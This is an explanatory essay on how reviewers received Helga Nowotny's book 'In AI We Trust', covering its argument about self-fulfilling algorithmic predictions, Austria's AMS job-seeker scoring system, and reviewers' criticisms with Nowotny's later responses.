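# Reception and criticism of Helga Nowotny's "In AI We Trust"

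## What does "In AI We Trust" argue?

*In AI We Trust: Power, Illusion and Control of Predictive Algorithms* (2021) is a book by the Austrian sociologist of science Helga Nowotny. Predictive algorithms are programs that use data about the past to estimate what a person, group or system will do next. Nowotny argues that people turn to them to gain control over an uncertain future, but lose some of that control when they behave as the algorithms predict.

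Nowotny is professor emerita of science and technology studies (STS) at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. STS examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. From 2010 to 2013 she was president of the European Research Council, which funds research across the EU. She started in law, teaching penal law and criminology in Vienna. After moving to New York with her husband, she decided "from one day to the next" to study sociology at Columbia University, as she and Esposito discuss in an interview for the journal *Sociologica*. One of her teachers there was Robert Merton, whose idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy is central to *In AI We Trust* (2021).

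The book also draws on her earlier work on social time and uncertainty. In *Eigenzeit* (1989), whose title means roughly "time of one's own", she argued that innovation was dissolving the line between present and future, because options that had seemed far off kept becoming available early. She also thinks people should embrace uncertainty. *In AI We Trust* combines these ideas to examine what happens to people's idea of the future once predictions about them are part of daily life.

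### The paradox of prediction

The book's argument starts with how predictive algorithms use data. They find regularities in records of past events and extend them forward. The result is a probability based on correlations, so it does not explain why anything happens. Nowotny does not object to this as such. In a short essay of the same title for The Montréal Review, Nowotny (2021) praises what algorithms have achieved in chess, Go, medical diagnostics and the prediction of how proteins fold. She adds that these are all well-defined domains with rules.

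Social behaviour is different, because people can learn of a prediction about themselves and respond to it. In another overview of the book, *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny points out that traditional statistics deal with averages and groups, while a predictive algorithm singles out the individual. She borrows the sociologist Elena Esposito's comparison with the oracle, which also told each person their own destiny. Someone who receives a personal forecast of disease easily forgets that it is only a probability. The mathematics makes the forecast seem objective, and hardly anyone can inspect how the program produced it. Nowotny thinks even bad news can bring relief, because the person at least seems to know what is coming.

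So people act on the forecast, and institutions do too. Nowotny mentions courts, insurers, health services, schools and unemployment offices that use algorithms to identify who is likely to benefit from their decisions.

Their action then makes the predicted outcome more likely, an effect Nowotny calls performativity. Nowotny (2022), in *La fe en la inteligencia artificial*, the Spanish edition of the book, traces the term to the philosophers J. L. Austin and Judith Butler, who examined how saying or performing something can itself affect what people do. She connects it with an older idea from sociology, the Thomas theorem of 1928, which holds that if people define a situation as real, it is real in its consequences. Merton later recast this as the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. The textbook example is a bank run, in which a sound bank fails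 because its depositors believe a rumour that it will fail and withdraw their money. Nowotny argues that sociologists have known about this effect for a long time and that it is time to apply that knowledge to algorithms.

If many predictions confirm themselves in this way, Nowotny concludes, the future begins to look settled, and people stop asking how it might be otherwise. She regards this as a step backwards. For most of history, people believed that gods or destiny had fixed the future. They began to see it as open and partly theirs to shape only in the last few centuries, under the influence of modern science and the Enlightenment. A society that follows its forecasts closely could lose that idea while feeling more in control than ever. This false sense of having mastered uncertainty is the "illusion" in the book's subtitle.

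A prediction has these effects only if people believe it. Nowotny's example of one that was not believed comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists had long used ordinary models and statistics to warn of a pandemic, but governments were still unprepared. She therefore locates the paradox in the mismatch between an abstract equation and a human belief that "may or may not be strong enough to propel us to action".

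### Why a self-fulfilling prediction is different from a wrong one

A forecast of rain on a day that stays dry is simply inaccurate, and everyone can see the mistake because the forecast did not affect the weather. A biased prediction is systematically wrong. It might underrate women's chances of finding work because the underlying records leave out many women who found it. Comparing the predictions with what later happened would still reveal the pattern.

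That check fails when the prediction has influenced the outcome. The two then agree because people acted on the prediction, and the more closely they agree, the more reliable the program appears. The problems can also occur together, as when skewed data produces a low score and the response to the score then confirms it.

One of the book's examples is the "AMS algorithm" of the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service. The system used a statistical formula to estimate job seekers' prospects and sorted them into groups with high, medium and low chances. The AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group and to leave the final decision in each case to its advisers, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Astrid Mager, a researcher at the Austrian Academy of Sciences who co-wrote a dossier on the system's fairness, singles out the example in *Das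 Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, her review of the German edition (Mager, 2023). She writes that the sorting led to bias and discrimination, affecting women and people with health impairments among others.

The AMS never introduced the system nationwide, so this example uses invented numbers to show how less support could confirm a low score. Two groups of 100 job seekers, one from district A and one from district B, have the same skills and the same will to work. In each group, 30 people would find a job within a year without a training course, and 50 would with one. But in the past the employment office ran its courses mainly in district A, so its records show better results there. An algorithm fitted to those records predicts that 50 people from A and 30 from B will find work. The office therefore places group A in the middle category and pays for courses, while group B goes in the low category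 and gets none. A year later, 50 people from A and 30 from B have jobs, as predicted.

Both predictions have come true exactly, so an auditor who compared them with the results would find no error. Once the office adds the new records to its data, the algorithm will again give people from B low scores. The records don't show that 20 more people from B would have found work if they had taken a course. Now suppose the advisers ignore the score for half of the B group and send those 50 people on courses. Of these, 25 find work, as do 15 of the other 50, for a total of 40 instead of the predicted 30.

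The legal dispute over the real system also centred on how far advisers would follow the score. Austria's data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned nationwide start, because it saw no sufficient legal basis and thought advisers might sometimes rely on the computed profile alone. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December. According to the later decision of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the lower court had found that advisers would settle on a plan only after talking with the job seeker, and that the AMS had issued guidelines to stop them from adopting the result without questioning it. The Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless overturned that first judgment and ordered a new review.

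On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban again. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court reasoned that advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the algorithm, so the system was not the automated decision-making that EU data protection law prohibits. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, so the authority could bring only an extraordinary one. The ruling came too late for the AMS, which had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered data storage. The deleted material included almost all of a development worth about 2.5 million euros. VOL.AT reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression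 calculations.

### The five chapters

The first chapter, "Life in the Digital Time Machine", is about time. It opens with the shared origins of the atomic bomb and the electronic computer in the 1940s (*In AI We Trust*, Perlego e-book edition), then contrasts three experiences of time. Preindustrial societies lived by cycles. The industrial age brought linear clock time and the expectation of a steadily improving future. Nowotny argues that this linear view of time has now broken down because people have to reckon with both the very long timescales of climate and geology and the digital time built into their devices. Predictive algorithms add to the strain by bringing the future into an already crowded present.

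The second chapter is about the "mirror world", Nowotny's name for the digital copy of people and things built from collected data. It discusses what she calls "digital others", such as robots, and the anxieties about identity they raise. One worry is that people come to believe an algorithm knows them better than they know themselves, and accept it as an authority on what is good for them.

In the third chapter, on progress, Nowotny sees the modern story of progress as resting on a belief in total control, which the environmental crisis has made hard to sustain. She also argues that happiness, once a collective state, has become an individual goal. openDemocracy's *The future needs wisdom going beyond the numbers with COVID-19* applies this argument to the shift of responsibility for health onto individuals and families. The chapter ends with enhancement, control and care, and the publisher's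 summary on Perlego expresses the hope that people can regain control and turn it into care.

In the fourth chapter, "Future Needs Wisdom", Nowotny argues that the ethics of AI is more than a checklist. She also warns against the lure of a digital Leviathan, a benevolent and far-sighted intelligence to which people might hand over their conflicts. The pandemic shaped the fifth chapter, whose title uses BC to mean "Before COVID-19" and AD to mean "After Domestication". In it, Nowotny takes up the idea that humans domesticated themselves, learning over a long evolution to value cooperation and curb aggression. She suggests that this capacity for cooperation may now extend to digital machines, with humans and machines adapting to each other, but says nobody knows where that will lead.

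### What the book asks for

Nowotny wants people to keep using predictive algorithms. She rejects both the enthusiasm that overlooks the social harms of digital technology and the dystopias that leave no room for hope. She asks for wisdom, meaning the judgement to use algorithms while knowing their limits and keeping the future open. The phrase "future needs wisdom" comes from a haiku she wrote after being dissatisfied with one an AI had composed for her discussion group at an AI conference. She compares uncritical reliance on prediction to flying through fog on autopilot, which the pilot sometimes has to switch off.

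Wisdom in this sense includes a demand for explanations. Nowotny agrees with the computer scientist Judea Pearl that real intelligence requires understanding cause and effect, including the ability to ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. She also sees this as a political matter, because holding someone to account for a decision depends on knowing what caused what, and only humans can take responsibility. If institutions act on correlations that nobody can explain, the people affected have no one to hold to account, which she regards as a danger to democracy.

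Nowotny finds a practical starting point in digital humanism, the view that the design of digital systems should start from human values and perspectives. She came across it by chance at a conference and describes it as a trend that is growing into a movement.

Nowotny also recommends long-term thinking. Borrowing from the physicist Stephen Hawking, she calls it "cathedral thinking", after the medieval builders who worked on churches that would outlast them. Mager explains that Nowotny considers it especially necessary for climate change, where calculated tipping points mean people need to act now for future generations.

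Four editions matter for the book's reception. Polity published the English hardback of *In AI We Trust* in September 2021, and Galaxia Gutenberg published Alfred Bosch's Spanish translation in October 2022. Matthes & Seitz in Berlin published the German edition, *Die KI sei mit euch*, with a new preface in 2023. The English paperback came out in 2024.

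## Who reviewed the book, and what did they praise?

*In AI We Trust* has received at least four reviews. The first, *Reboot AI with human values* by the AI policy specialist Reema Patel, appeared in the science journal *Nature* on 5 October 2021, the month after the book was published. Karamjit Gill, the founding editor of *AI & Society*, reviewed it in that journal in January 2022 (pp. 411–414). Mager, who works in science and technology studies, reviewed the German edition for the sociology website Soziopolis on 14 December 2023. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who directs work on Benedictine spirituality and the environment at a seminary in Minnesota, wrote an undated review of the 2024 paperback for theceme.org, the website of the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics. The philosopher Paul Dicken may have written a fifth review. He reviewed a book about life with algorithms and AI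 for the website Law & Liberty, but his author page there does not name the book.

A search for newspaper reviews in English, German, Spanish and Italian found none, though some may be behind paywalls. The four confirmed reviews all come from academic or specialist publications. The book also has Spanish, German and Italian editions. LUISS University Press published the Italian one, *Le macchine di Dio* ("The Machines of God"), in May 2022. A Chinese translation was under way, according to IFDT, a Belgrade research institute that announced a talk by Nowotny on the book.

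Patel and Gill reviewed the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the time Mager reviewed it, Nowotny had added a preface about OpenAI's GPT-4 to *Die KI sei mit euch* (2023). Mager does not discuss the preface, so her praise is for the original argument about prediction.

### Praise for the book's breadth

Patel, Mager and Herzfeld all admired how much ground the book covers. Nowotny intended this breadth to remedy what she disliked in other books on AI. In the introduction, she writes that reading them left her stuffed with information but intellectually undernourished. Much of what she read seemed hurried, speculative and lacking in historical perspective. She also found that specialists seldom talked to each other. People who wrote about the future of work rarely spoke to the engineers designing automated systems, while humanities scholars retreated into history to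 defend human values.

Nowotny's training in science and technology studies (STS) suggested another approach. When someone presents a technology as entirely new, STS scholars compare it with earlier technologies and the societies that adopted them. She also wanted to connect the forecasts people receive as individuals with the effects of digital technology on whole societies. She suspects that people trust a predictive algorithm because its message reaches them personally, yet distrust "the digital system" because it seems impersonal.

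In a review in *Nature*, Patel credits Nowotny with making connections across economics, philosophy, law, STS, history and sociology. In one of Patel's examples, Nowotny examines the belief that technology always benefits everyone. She draws on the historian Yuval Harari and the economist Robert Shiller, whose work on how stories spread helps explain why the belief survives. She then asks what progress means to American working-class men if half of them earn less than their fathers did at the same age. In another example, from law, Nowotny argues that data is a social good and that property rights are the wrong framework for it.

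Patel begins with a plaque displayed at NASA's Johnson Space Center in the 1980s: "In God we trust. All others must bring data." The book's title plays on the first sentence, but Patel thinks Nowotny is more concerned with the second. Organisations adopt algorithms because they are based on data, then trust that they work without collecting data to check. This reading is useful for anyone who buys or regulates such systems, but it covers only part of Nowotny's argument. In the earlier example of the two districts, the employment office could have checked its predictions and found them perfectly accurate, because its own decisions had made them come true.

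Patel also welcomes Nowotny's view that wisdom has to be more than a technical fix. Many people propose "explainability", meaning that people can follow how an AI system makes its decisions, as a cure-all. Patel points to work by the economist Diane Coyle and the computer scientist Adrian Weller on why this creates new tensions. An algorithm's designers have to state which values and political choices it will serve, whereas human policymakers negotiate trade-offs and often leave them unstated. Patel's example is the 2020 dispute in the UK over an algorithm that used past data to predict pupils' exam results. The dispute suggests that explaining how an algorithm works can start a political argument as easily as settle one.

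Herzfeld is more guarded. After several objections, she calls the book engaging, though not easy. She likes its range across history, social settings and possible technological futures, and she can imagine it sparking debate among graduate students in the social sciences and humanities as well as interested general readers. She also agrees with Nowotny that current attempts to give AI programs ethical principles reduce ethics to a checklist, and she calls the appeal for AI research to draw on the humanities "vital", even if she finds it vague.

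Herzfeld's summary of the first chapter also helps explain what Nowotny's research on time adds. Digital technologies extend people's reach in space by letting them communicate across the globe almost instantly, but compress their sense of time. Telescopes and DNA analysis bring the distant past into view, forecasts of weather, traffic and financial markets do the same for the future, and people have to deal with all of it in the present.

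According to Mager, the book stands out for combining this long history with research on time and uncertainty. The history she describes begins with the passage from the Middle Ages to modernity, when religion lost influence and science increasingly gave Western societies their sense of meaning. Governments came to rely on technology to steer society. Many people came to see it as the force behind social change and a solution to social problems, a view known as techno-utopianism. Mager is convinced by Nowotny's argument that this view now takes the form of algorithmic prediction.

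The research on uncertainty helps explain the appeal. Mager gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments facing dangers they could not foresee made computer modelling central to their decisions. The models helped them plan but could also encourage the illusion of control.

Mager values historical context, as one might expect from someone in Nowotny's field. She teaches science and technology studies at the University of Vienna and studies search engines and other algorithmic systems. Her praise is the most informative of the three because she shows in some detail how the history relates to a system she has studied.

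### From counting populations to scoring job seekers

The example comes from the book's chapter on wisdom. In the 18th century, states turned to statistics to govern growing populations efficiently. As Mager recounts, officials began to sort individuals into groups by age, sex, origin, religion or criminal record. They used these classifications in taxation, public hygiene and mental health.

The figures also gained authority, and Nowotny writes that quantification and trust in numbers as a source of objectivity have shaped public policy and administration ever since. Mager adds that the history of technology has many cases of people accepting numbers and images as correct even when these contradicted expert judgement.

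Nowotny traces prediction partly to physics. Statistical mechanics uses probabilities to describe very large numbers of particles, and its predictions led scientists to begin seeing natural laws as statistical. Quantum mechanics then raised the question of what role chance plays in those laws. Prediction could spread throughout society only after computers had become powerful enough and the large internet companies had built businesses on data. A predictive algorithm classifies people, much as the early state statisticians did, and then uses the classification to forecast what each person will do.

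The AMS system fits this account well because it classified job seekers to forecast their prospects. It relied on regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI, so someone who studied only the newest AI systems might leave it out, although it raises the problems that concern Nowotny.

Researchers could learn a lot by studying the AMS system without the history. They could test whether the scores were less accurate for women than for men, or sit in on meetings to see how often advisers overrode the scores. But they might take it for granted that an employment office divides people by sex and health, and that a number calculated from those categories seems more objective than an adviser's impression. The history shows that both habits are older than computers and that governments developed them for their own administrative purposes.

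If advisers defer to scores because their institution has long treated numbers as objective, correcting the bias in the data will not stop them. It could even make them defer more, since they would have one less reason to question a score. The AMS addressed this separate problem in its guidelines, which told advisers not to adopt the result unquestioningly.

The history also helps show what has changed, since the early statisticians described groups and an algorithm scores individuals. If 30 out of every 100 people with a certain profile found work in the past, the algorithm gives the next person with that profile a 30 percent chance. But Mager points out that this probability is calculated from groups and may have nothing to do with the individual case. An adviser who overlooks this may withhold help from someone who would have found work with it.

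States classified people long before algorithms existed, but that does not show why the AMS wanted one. Mager says only that the old classifications were early forerunners "if you will". An employment service with too little money would need some way to set priorities whatever governments did in the 18th century. Only evidence about the AMS, such as what its managers said when they commissioned the system, could show that an inherited trust in numbers influenced it. The history does explain where the categories and their authority came from, which a study limited to the present system could easily miss.

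### Endorsements and interviews

Four academics praise the book on the publisher's sales page. Michèle Lamont of Harvard University admires Nowotny's intellectual range and calls the book the "go-to" guide for the decades ahead. Sally Wyatt of Maastricht University, like Mager, notes that Nowotny draws on her earlier work on time and uncertainty. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, highlights how readily imperfect predictions become policies. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the mechanisation of information processing with the earlier mechanisation of energy and says the current change requires multidisciplinary scholarship.

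These endorsements are weaker evidence than the reviews. Publishers choose them to help sell a book, so readers would not expect them to contain objections. Lamont was also close to the project, so she knew the work well but was not an independent judge of it. In the acknowledgements, Nowotny especially thanks her for intellectual and moral support throughout the book's long preparation, and says Lamont had answered all her queries since they first discussed it.

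Schölkopf, a prominent machine-learning researcher, would be less likely to endorse a sociologist's book on algorithms if he thought it badly misrepresented them. But his few sentences of general praise don't show that he agreed with its claims about society.

The publisher also quotes Patel's review on the same sales page. The publisher kept her description of the book as a "fascinating and timely meditation" but cut her main reason for the praise, the list of six fields that Nowotny connects.

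Limorenko, a doctoral candidate in neuroscience at the Swiss university EPFL, interviewed Nowotny about the book for the New Books Network, a podcast network for authors. The invitation shows that the book interested at least one scientist outside the social sciences, but the written introduction reuses the publisher's description and contains no assessment by Limorenko. The interview can clarify what Nowotny meant, as can Nowotny's essay in The Montréal Review and her overview for the FEBS Network, a website for life scientists, but independent readers are the ones to judge whether her argument is right.

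## What did reviewers criticise, and do the criticisms hold?

Two reviewers, Herzfeld and Mager, ask what Nowotny's call for wisdom would mean in practice. Herzfeld reads Nowotny as wanting AI researchers to adopt a new ethos that embraces ambiguity and draws on the humanities and our cultural heritage. Herzfeld finds this reasonable but thinks Nowotny is vague about how to achieve it. She asks how AI programs could embrace ambiguity and still be useful, and whose heritage they should embody. She shares Nowotny's dislike of ethics checklists but finds little in the book to replace them.

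Mager objects only in the last sentence of an otherwise approving review. She writes that readers have to imagine for themselves whether wisdom includes radical measures on the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation. Her tone is milder than Herzfeld's, but she asks for more. Herzfeld wants a better way to build and govern AI, while Mager wants to know whether Nowotny would change the economy around it.

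Patel, who works on AI policy, takes the opposite view in her review for *Nature*. She says Nowotny asks provocative questions and "does not become too prescriptive", which she calls the mark of a good book. She doesn't explain why she prefers a book without recommendations. One plausible reason is that Nowotny writes about courts, insurers, schools and employment offices in many countries, and a rule written for one of them would probably suit the others badly.

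Herzfeld's objection does not undermine the book's account of prediction. People may make predictions come true by acting on them even if Nowotny doesn't know how to stop this. The objection does bear on wisdom, which Nowotny offers as a remedy, because a remedy has to help people choose between courses of action.

Both sides in the dispute over the AMS algorithm could have quoted Nowotny's advice to use algorithms while remembering what they cannot do. The data protection authority wanted to stop the system and the AMS wanted to keep it, though both knew that the algorithm had limits and wanted a human being to make the decision. The book's questions deserve Patel's praise, but Herzfeld has a point about its answer.

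### What the chapter on wisdom supplies

The fourth chapter, "Future Needs Wisdom", is the obvious place to look for more. Nowotny divides it into three sections, on why wisdom is needed, why ethics is more than a checklist, and the lasting appeal of the Leviathan. The headings describe a need and two dangers, but they don't indicate that she proposes a method or an institution. The passages Mager quotes from the chapter, on the rise of state statistics, help explain why officials defer to numbers but give little guidance on how to stop.

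Another passage from the book, quoted by openDemocracy, bears on Herzfeld's question about ambiguity. Nowotny sees a "fundamental incompatibility" between policy-making and prediction by algorithm. Policy decisions usually involve trade-offs between aims that have no common measure, whereas a machine-learning system maximises a single quantity, using criteria that someone has explicitly weighted. She writes that such systems "do not tolerate ambiguity". If so, she can hardly expect the programs themselves to embrace it. That task falls to the people who design and use them, which fits Herzfeld's description of the proposal as an ethos for research and development.

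In an invented example, an employment office has 100 places on a training course. If it gives them to the people likely to benefit most, 25 more people will find work. If it reserves half the places for those who have been unemployed longest, only 18 more will. The office wants to increase employment and to help the people in greatest difficulty, but it has never decided how much of one aim it would give up for the other.

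A program instructed to maximise employment will choose the first plan, and nobody will discuss the alternative. A program that presents both plans leaves the decision to the office. It saves less time, because officials still have to argue about what they want, but it shows them that reserving the places would mean seven fewer jobs. So an algorithm can be useful without resolving an ambiguity about aims. This answer to Herzfeld is consistent with Nowotny's argument, though the reader has to work it out.

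Asking for an alternative to a checklist is also a little unfair if only another set of instructions would count. Wisdom, as Nowotny uses the word, is a form of judgement, which people need when rules don't tell them what to do. But she could still describe the conditions under which people exercise it well. For example, an adviser needs enough time to talk to the job seeker, permission to overrule the score, and some protection if the decision turns out badly. According to Mager, Nowotny wants society to cultivate wisdom so that people better understand how AI affects and limits their freedom to act. Describing these conditions would show how society might do so.

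The openDemocracy writer found the idea more practical than Herzfeld did and applied it to the COVID-19 pandemic, using the example of the effective reproduction number, the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the virus. Researchers can't observe this number, so they infer it from deaths, hospital admissions and intensive-care cases. Governments that treat it as a hard fact tend to look for technical solutions, such as vaccination programmes and mask mandates, without finding out why people do or don't go along with them. The writer cites the historian Sara Silverstein, who argues that better living and working conditions are the most effective protection against pandemics.

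That is a concrete policy, but it comes from Silverstein and the writer who applied her work. A sympathetic reader used Nowotny's idea to see what was missing from pandemic policy, then supplied the remedy. Mager's remark about the reader's imagination fits this rather well.

Nowotny does have a principled reason for restraint. In the introduction to the 2021 book, she criticises modern societies for their overconfidence in planning. In *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* ("Future Needs Wisdom"), a partly autobiographical book published in January 2026, she urges people to recognise the limits of what they can plan and to embrace uncertainty. A detailed blueprint for governing AI would not fit well with that view. Still, uncertainty is mainly an argument against plans that nobody can reverse, and it strengthens the case for trials. For example, an employment office could try out a scoring system in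 one town for a year, send some low-scoring people on courses anyway, and compare the results before deciding whether to continue.

Herzfeld's question about cultural heritage is good, but the reason she gives for it is weaker. She writes that AI is biased towards Western culture because most current programs learn only from English text. By 2024 the leading language models had learned from text in many languages, although English still dominated. Her argument also doesn't apply to systems like the AMS algorithm, which calculated its scores from employment records. But somebody still had to decide what that algorithm counted as success. An office that counts any job found quickly will produce different scores from one that counts only jobs that last. So the choice of values is a problem for the predictive systems in Nowotny's book as well as for chatbots.

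### The pandemic chapter

Herzfeld's comments on the book's form are milder. She says in passing that it is "not an easy read". After the general call for a new approach to AI ethics, she did not expect the last chapter to discuss how social distancing changed work and social life. To her the chapter reads "somewhat more like a coda or appendix", and Nowotny returns to her main thesis only in its last few pages.

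This is easy to understand given how the book came about. Nowotny says she wrote most of it before the pandemic and some of it during lockdowns. But she does use the pandemic in her argument, as her example of a prediction that governments failed to act on. She also introduces the chapter's other theme, human self-domestication, well before the end. In the introduction to the Spanish edition, she describes the joint evolution of humans and digital machines as the book's wider framework.

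So the material belongs in the book, and Herzfeld's criticism is right mainly about where Nowotny put it. The order also makes the lack of proposals more noticeable. After a chapter on why the future needs wisdom, a reader might reasonably hope for examples of wisdom in practice, but the next chapter turns to a virus and working from home.

### The Anthropocene without AI's energy use

Herzfeld has a more serious complaint about coverage. Nowotny opens the book with the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity is changing the whole planet, so Herzfeld expected some discussion of the large amounts of energy and water that AI consumes. She found none. She concluded that Nowotny must be using the term in a social sense, to mean the way digital technology changes people, and suggested that Nowotny should have explained this or dropped the term.

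The introduction does not support that reading. Nowotny writes there about climate change, biodiversity loss, acidifying oceans and plastic waste, so she uses the word in its ordinary ecological sense. She also connects AI with the environment in one respect, explaining in her overview of the book that AI can model complex systems and help people foresee the tipping points at which those systems might collapse. Herzfeld therefore goes slightly too far when she says that Nowotny never really discusses how AI and climate change intersect.

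Nowotny treats AI as an instrument for understanding the damage to the planet and leaves out its own share in causing it. This omission is harder to defend because she complains in the introduction that people rarely think about digitalisation and sustainability together. The electricity that computers use is the most direct connection between the two, so anyone joining the subjects would be expected to mention it.

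The book's age is a fair defence on water but a weaker one on energy. Nowotny dated her acknowledgements January 2021, whereas Herzfeld was reviewing a 2024 paperback, by which time data centres had become a common topic in the news. Estimates of AI's water use attracted wide attention only in 2023. But in 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum had already published estimates of the energy used to train language models, which Nowotny could have used. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which examines the resources the technology consumes, came out five months before Nowotny's book, but by then she had finished her manuscript.

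Nowotny has since addressed, in outline, the complaint that she overlooked AI's use of natural resources. In *Bringing back friction*, an article published by Cambridge University Press, Nowotny (2025) describes data centres as consuming "an inordinate amount of energy and water" and counts this among the harms that societies must avert, contain or compensate for. She also mentions the raw materials that go into the hardware, but she gives no figures and does not say who should pay.

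### The German preface

Nowotny has also said more about how to govern AI. Some of her later writing is relevant to the reviewers' objections, but none of it is a reply to them. She wrote the preface to the German edition before Mager reviewed that edition, and *Bringing back friction* does not mention any of the reviews.

The preface is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Nowotny describes the release of ChatGPT as a large experiment on people who had not been told they were taking part. She notes that such systems had no approval procedure and no protocol to limit the damage while the public tried them. She contrasts this with road traffic, aviation, new medicines and nuclear power, where safety rules developed over time, often after conflict and failure. She wants a comprehensive risk assessment, followed by enforceable risk management.

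This gives wisdom more practical content than the reviewers found in the original book. A reader can at least picture what an approval procedure for AI might look like, because medicines already have one. Nowotny also argues that outside researchers cannot properly test the large companies' promises about safety, because no university has the companies' computing power or data.

Her boldest suggestion is that controlling AI may take entirely new institutions and a new kind of lawmaking that continuously responds to people's experience with AI, or even anticipates it. She writes that legislation always lags behind technology, and compares the two to Achilles and the tortoise. She welcomes what Europe and the United States are doing but doubts that it will bring the degree of control people expect over other technologies.

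This comes closest to what Herzfeld wanted, although the "perhaps" makes it only a tentative proposal. Companies and citizens need to know what the rules are, which is difficult if the law changes continuously. Somebody would have to decide how often to revise the rules, on what evidence, and whether parliament had to approve each change. If an agency could rewrite them on its own, the law might keep up with the technology but weaken the democratic control that Nowotny wants to protect. The proposal is a promising start, but it needs answers to these questions.

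In the preface, Nowotny also discusses "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. She writes that, besides the technical hurdles, someone has to settle which values should be binding and for whom. This is essentially a more general form of Herzfeld's question about heritage. Nowotny recognises the problem, but that alone doesn't help a developer decide what to do when two cultures disagree.

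Nowotny is sceptical about a simpler measure, the six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute proposed in an open letter in March 2023. More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed the letter. She thinks nobody could realistically carry out or monitor such a pause, but she finds many of the reasons for it sensible. She also reports the objection that the letter added to the hype about AI by suggesting that machines were close to matching human intelligence. Critics of the letter asked why the debate was always about future dangers to humanity and so rarely about the people AI already affects or those who finance it for profit.

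At that point Nowotny only raised the possibility that talk of existential risk, meaning that AI might wipe out humanity, served to distract from nearer threats such as lost jobs and weakened democracies. By 2025 she was convinced, and in *Bringing back friction* she calls the companies' warnings a "willful distraction" and says AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. Her evidence is that these companies keep building the technology.

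That argument is weak because a company may believe that a technology is dangerous and build it anyway, expecting its competitors to do the same. The argument also doesn't explain warnings from outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel Prize Nowotny mentions in the same article, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. No reviewer had asked her about existential risk, so this part of her later work doesn't respond to their criticisms.

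### "Bringing back friction"

The article's main idea, friction, is a better answer to Herzfeld. Nowotny uses the word to mean the disagreement, delay and resistance people meet when they try to do something together. Her contrasting example is AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures. It succeeded partly because the problem was well defined and the team had enormous computing power and a public database that thousands of scientists had filled over many years. Nowotny worries that people will want to apply this smooth way of working to society, where they often cannot even agree on what the problem is.

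Nowotny accepts that in some places AI should operate exactly as intended, without friction. Where people disagree about the goal, she wants them to take the time to argue about it. This gives a fairly clear answer to Herzfeld's question about ambiguity and usefulness, which is to keep the efficiency for well-defined problems and give some of it up for contested ones. Nowotny also quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who says that reducing friction in computing is easy but finding the right amount for a given application is a major challenge. She does not offer a way to find that amount.

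The article's most concrete safeguard is being able to appeal to human judgement. But Nowotny immediately points out that the more automated a system becomes, the more likely a machine will handle the appeals too. Appeals are also harder to win if the prediction has fulfilled itself. In the earlier example of the two districts, a woman from district B who appealed against her low score would probably lose, because the record matches the prediction. To help her, the official would have to ask how she might do with a training course. A right of appeal is worth having, but officials would need to consider this question when they hear appeals.

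Other proposals in the article remain general. Nowotny says that an AI system must meet "explicitly humanistic criteria and standards" if it is to be a companion or co-worker, but she does not list them. She repeats that ethics "is not a checklist", so Herzfeld's objection applies here almost unchanged. Nowotny also writes that an overarching framework for governing AI is lacking. That may be true worldwide, but the EU's AI Act had been in force since August 2024 and includes rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. She could have discussed those rules and said what a humanistic standard should add to them.

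In the Complexity Science Hub's February 2026 interview, *Wisdom is what our future needs*, Nowotny said wisdom meant being open to experience, approaching knowledge from different perspectives, and being prepared for things to change unexpectedly. This describes a wise person more than a wise institution. So does her call for young people to become "competent rebels", who question the existing order but first learn its rules and gather solid evidence. An adviser who overrules a score for good reasons would fit that description, but whether she could do so would depend on the employment office.

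Mager's question about radical measures is still largely open. In her lecture *AI as an Agent of Change*, given in Vienna in November 2023, Nowotny (2023) listed "the necessity of regulation" and the present concentration of economic power among her topics. Two months later she published a policy brief on Europe's plans for a green and a digital transition, titled *Weiter machen wie bisher ist keine Option* ("Carrying on as before is not an option") (Nowotny, 2024). By 2025 she was criticising companies for taking authors' work without consent or payment, and for using AI to replace workers when it could extend their skills. On replacing workers, she follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calls for a different business model, but she adds that such a change is "nowhere in sight". She names no tax, ownership rule or limit on company size that might achieve it.

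## How does the book compare with other sociological critiques of AI?

Three of the reviewers each mention another critic of AI. Patel refers to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, Mager to the Harvard Business School professor emerita Shoshana Zuboff, and Herzfeld to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. These comparisons are very brief, so readers have to work out most of the differences themselves.

### O'Neil, Zuboff and Vallor

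In her review for Nature, Patel writes that Nowotny wants human wisdom to take charge of the future rather than leave it to "weapons of math destruction", O'Neil's name for secret, large-scale scoring systems that harm people. According to Scientific American's review, the main warning of O'Neil's 2016 book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is that algorithms can perpetuate inequality.

O'Neil also described scores that confirm themselves. For example, some employers check applicants' credit histories, so someone with a bad record doesn't get the job, falls further behind on bills, and ends up with a worse record. The applicant may never have seen the score, let alone believed it. Nowotny also discusses institutions that act on predictions, but she is more interested in what happens when people believe predictions about themselves. Her argument therefore gives a reason to worry about some systems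 that O'Neil's definition would leave out, such as a health forecast that is accurate and open to inspection.

On the large internet companies, Mager credits Zuboff with showing how much data their algorithms use and how this leads to mass surveillance and the targeting of individuals for commercial and political purposes. She then returns to Nowotny for the effects on discrimination and people's experience of time. Mager seems to regard the two authors as complementary, with Zuboff explaining the economics.

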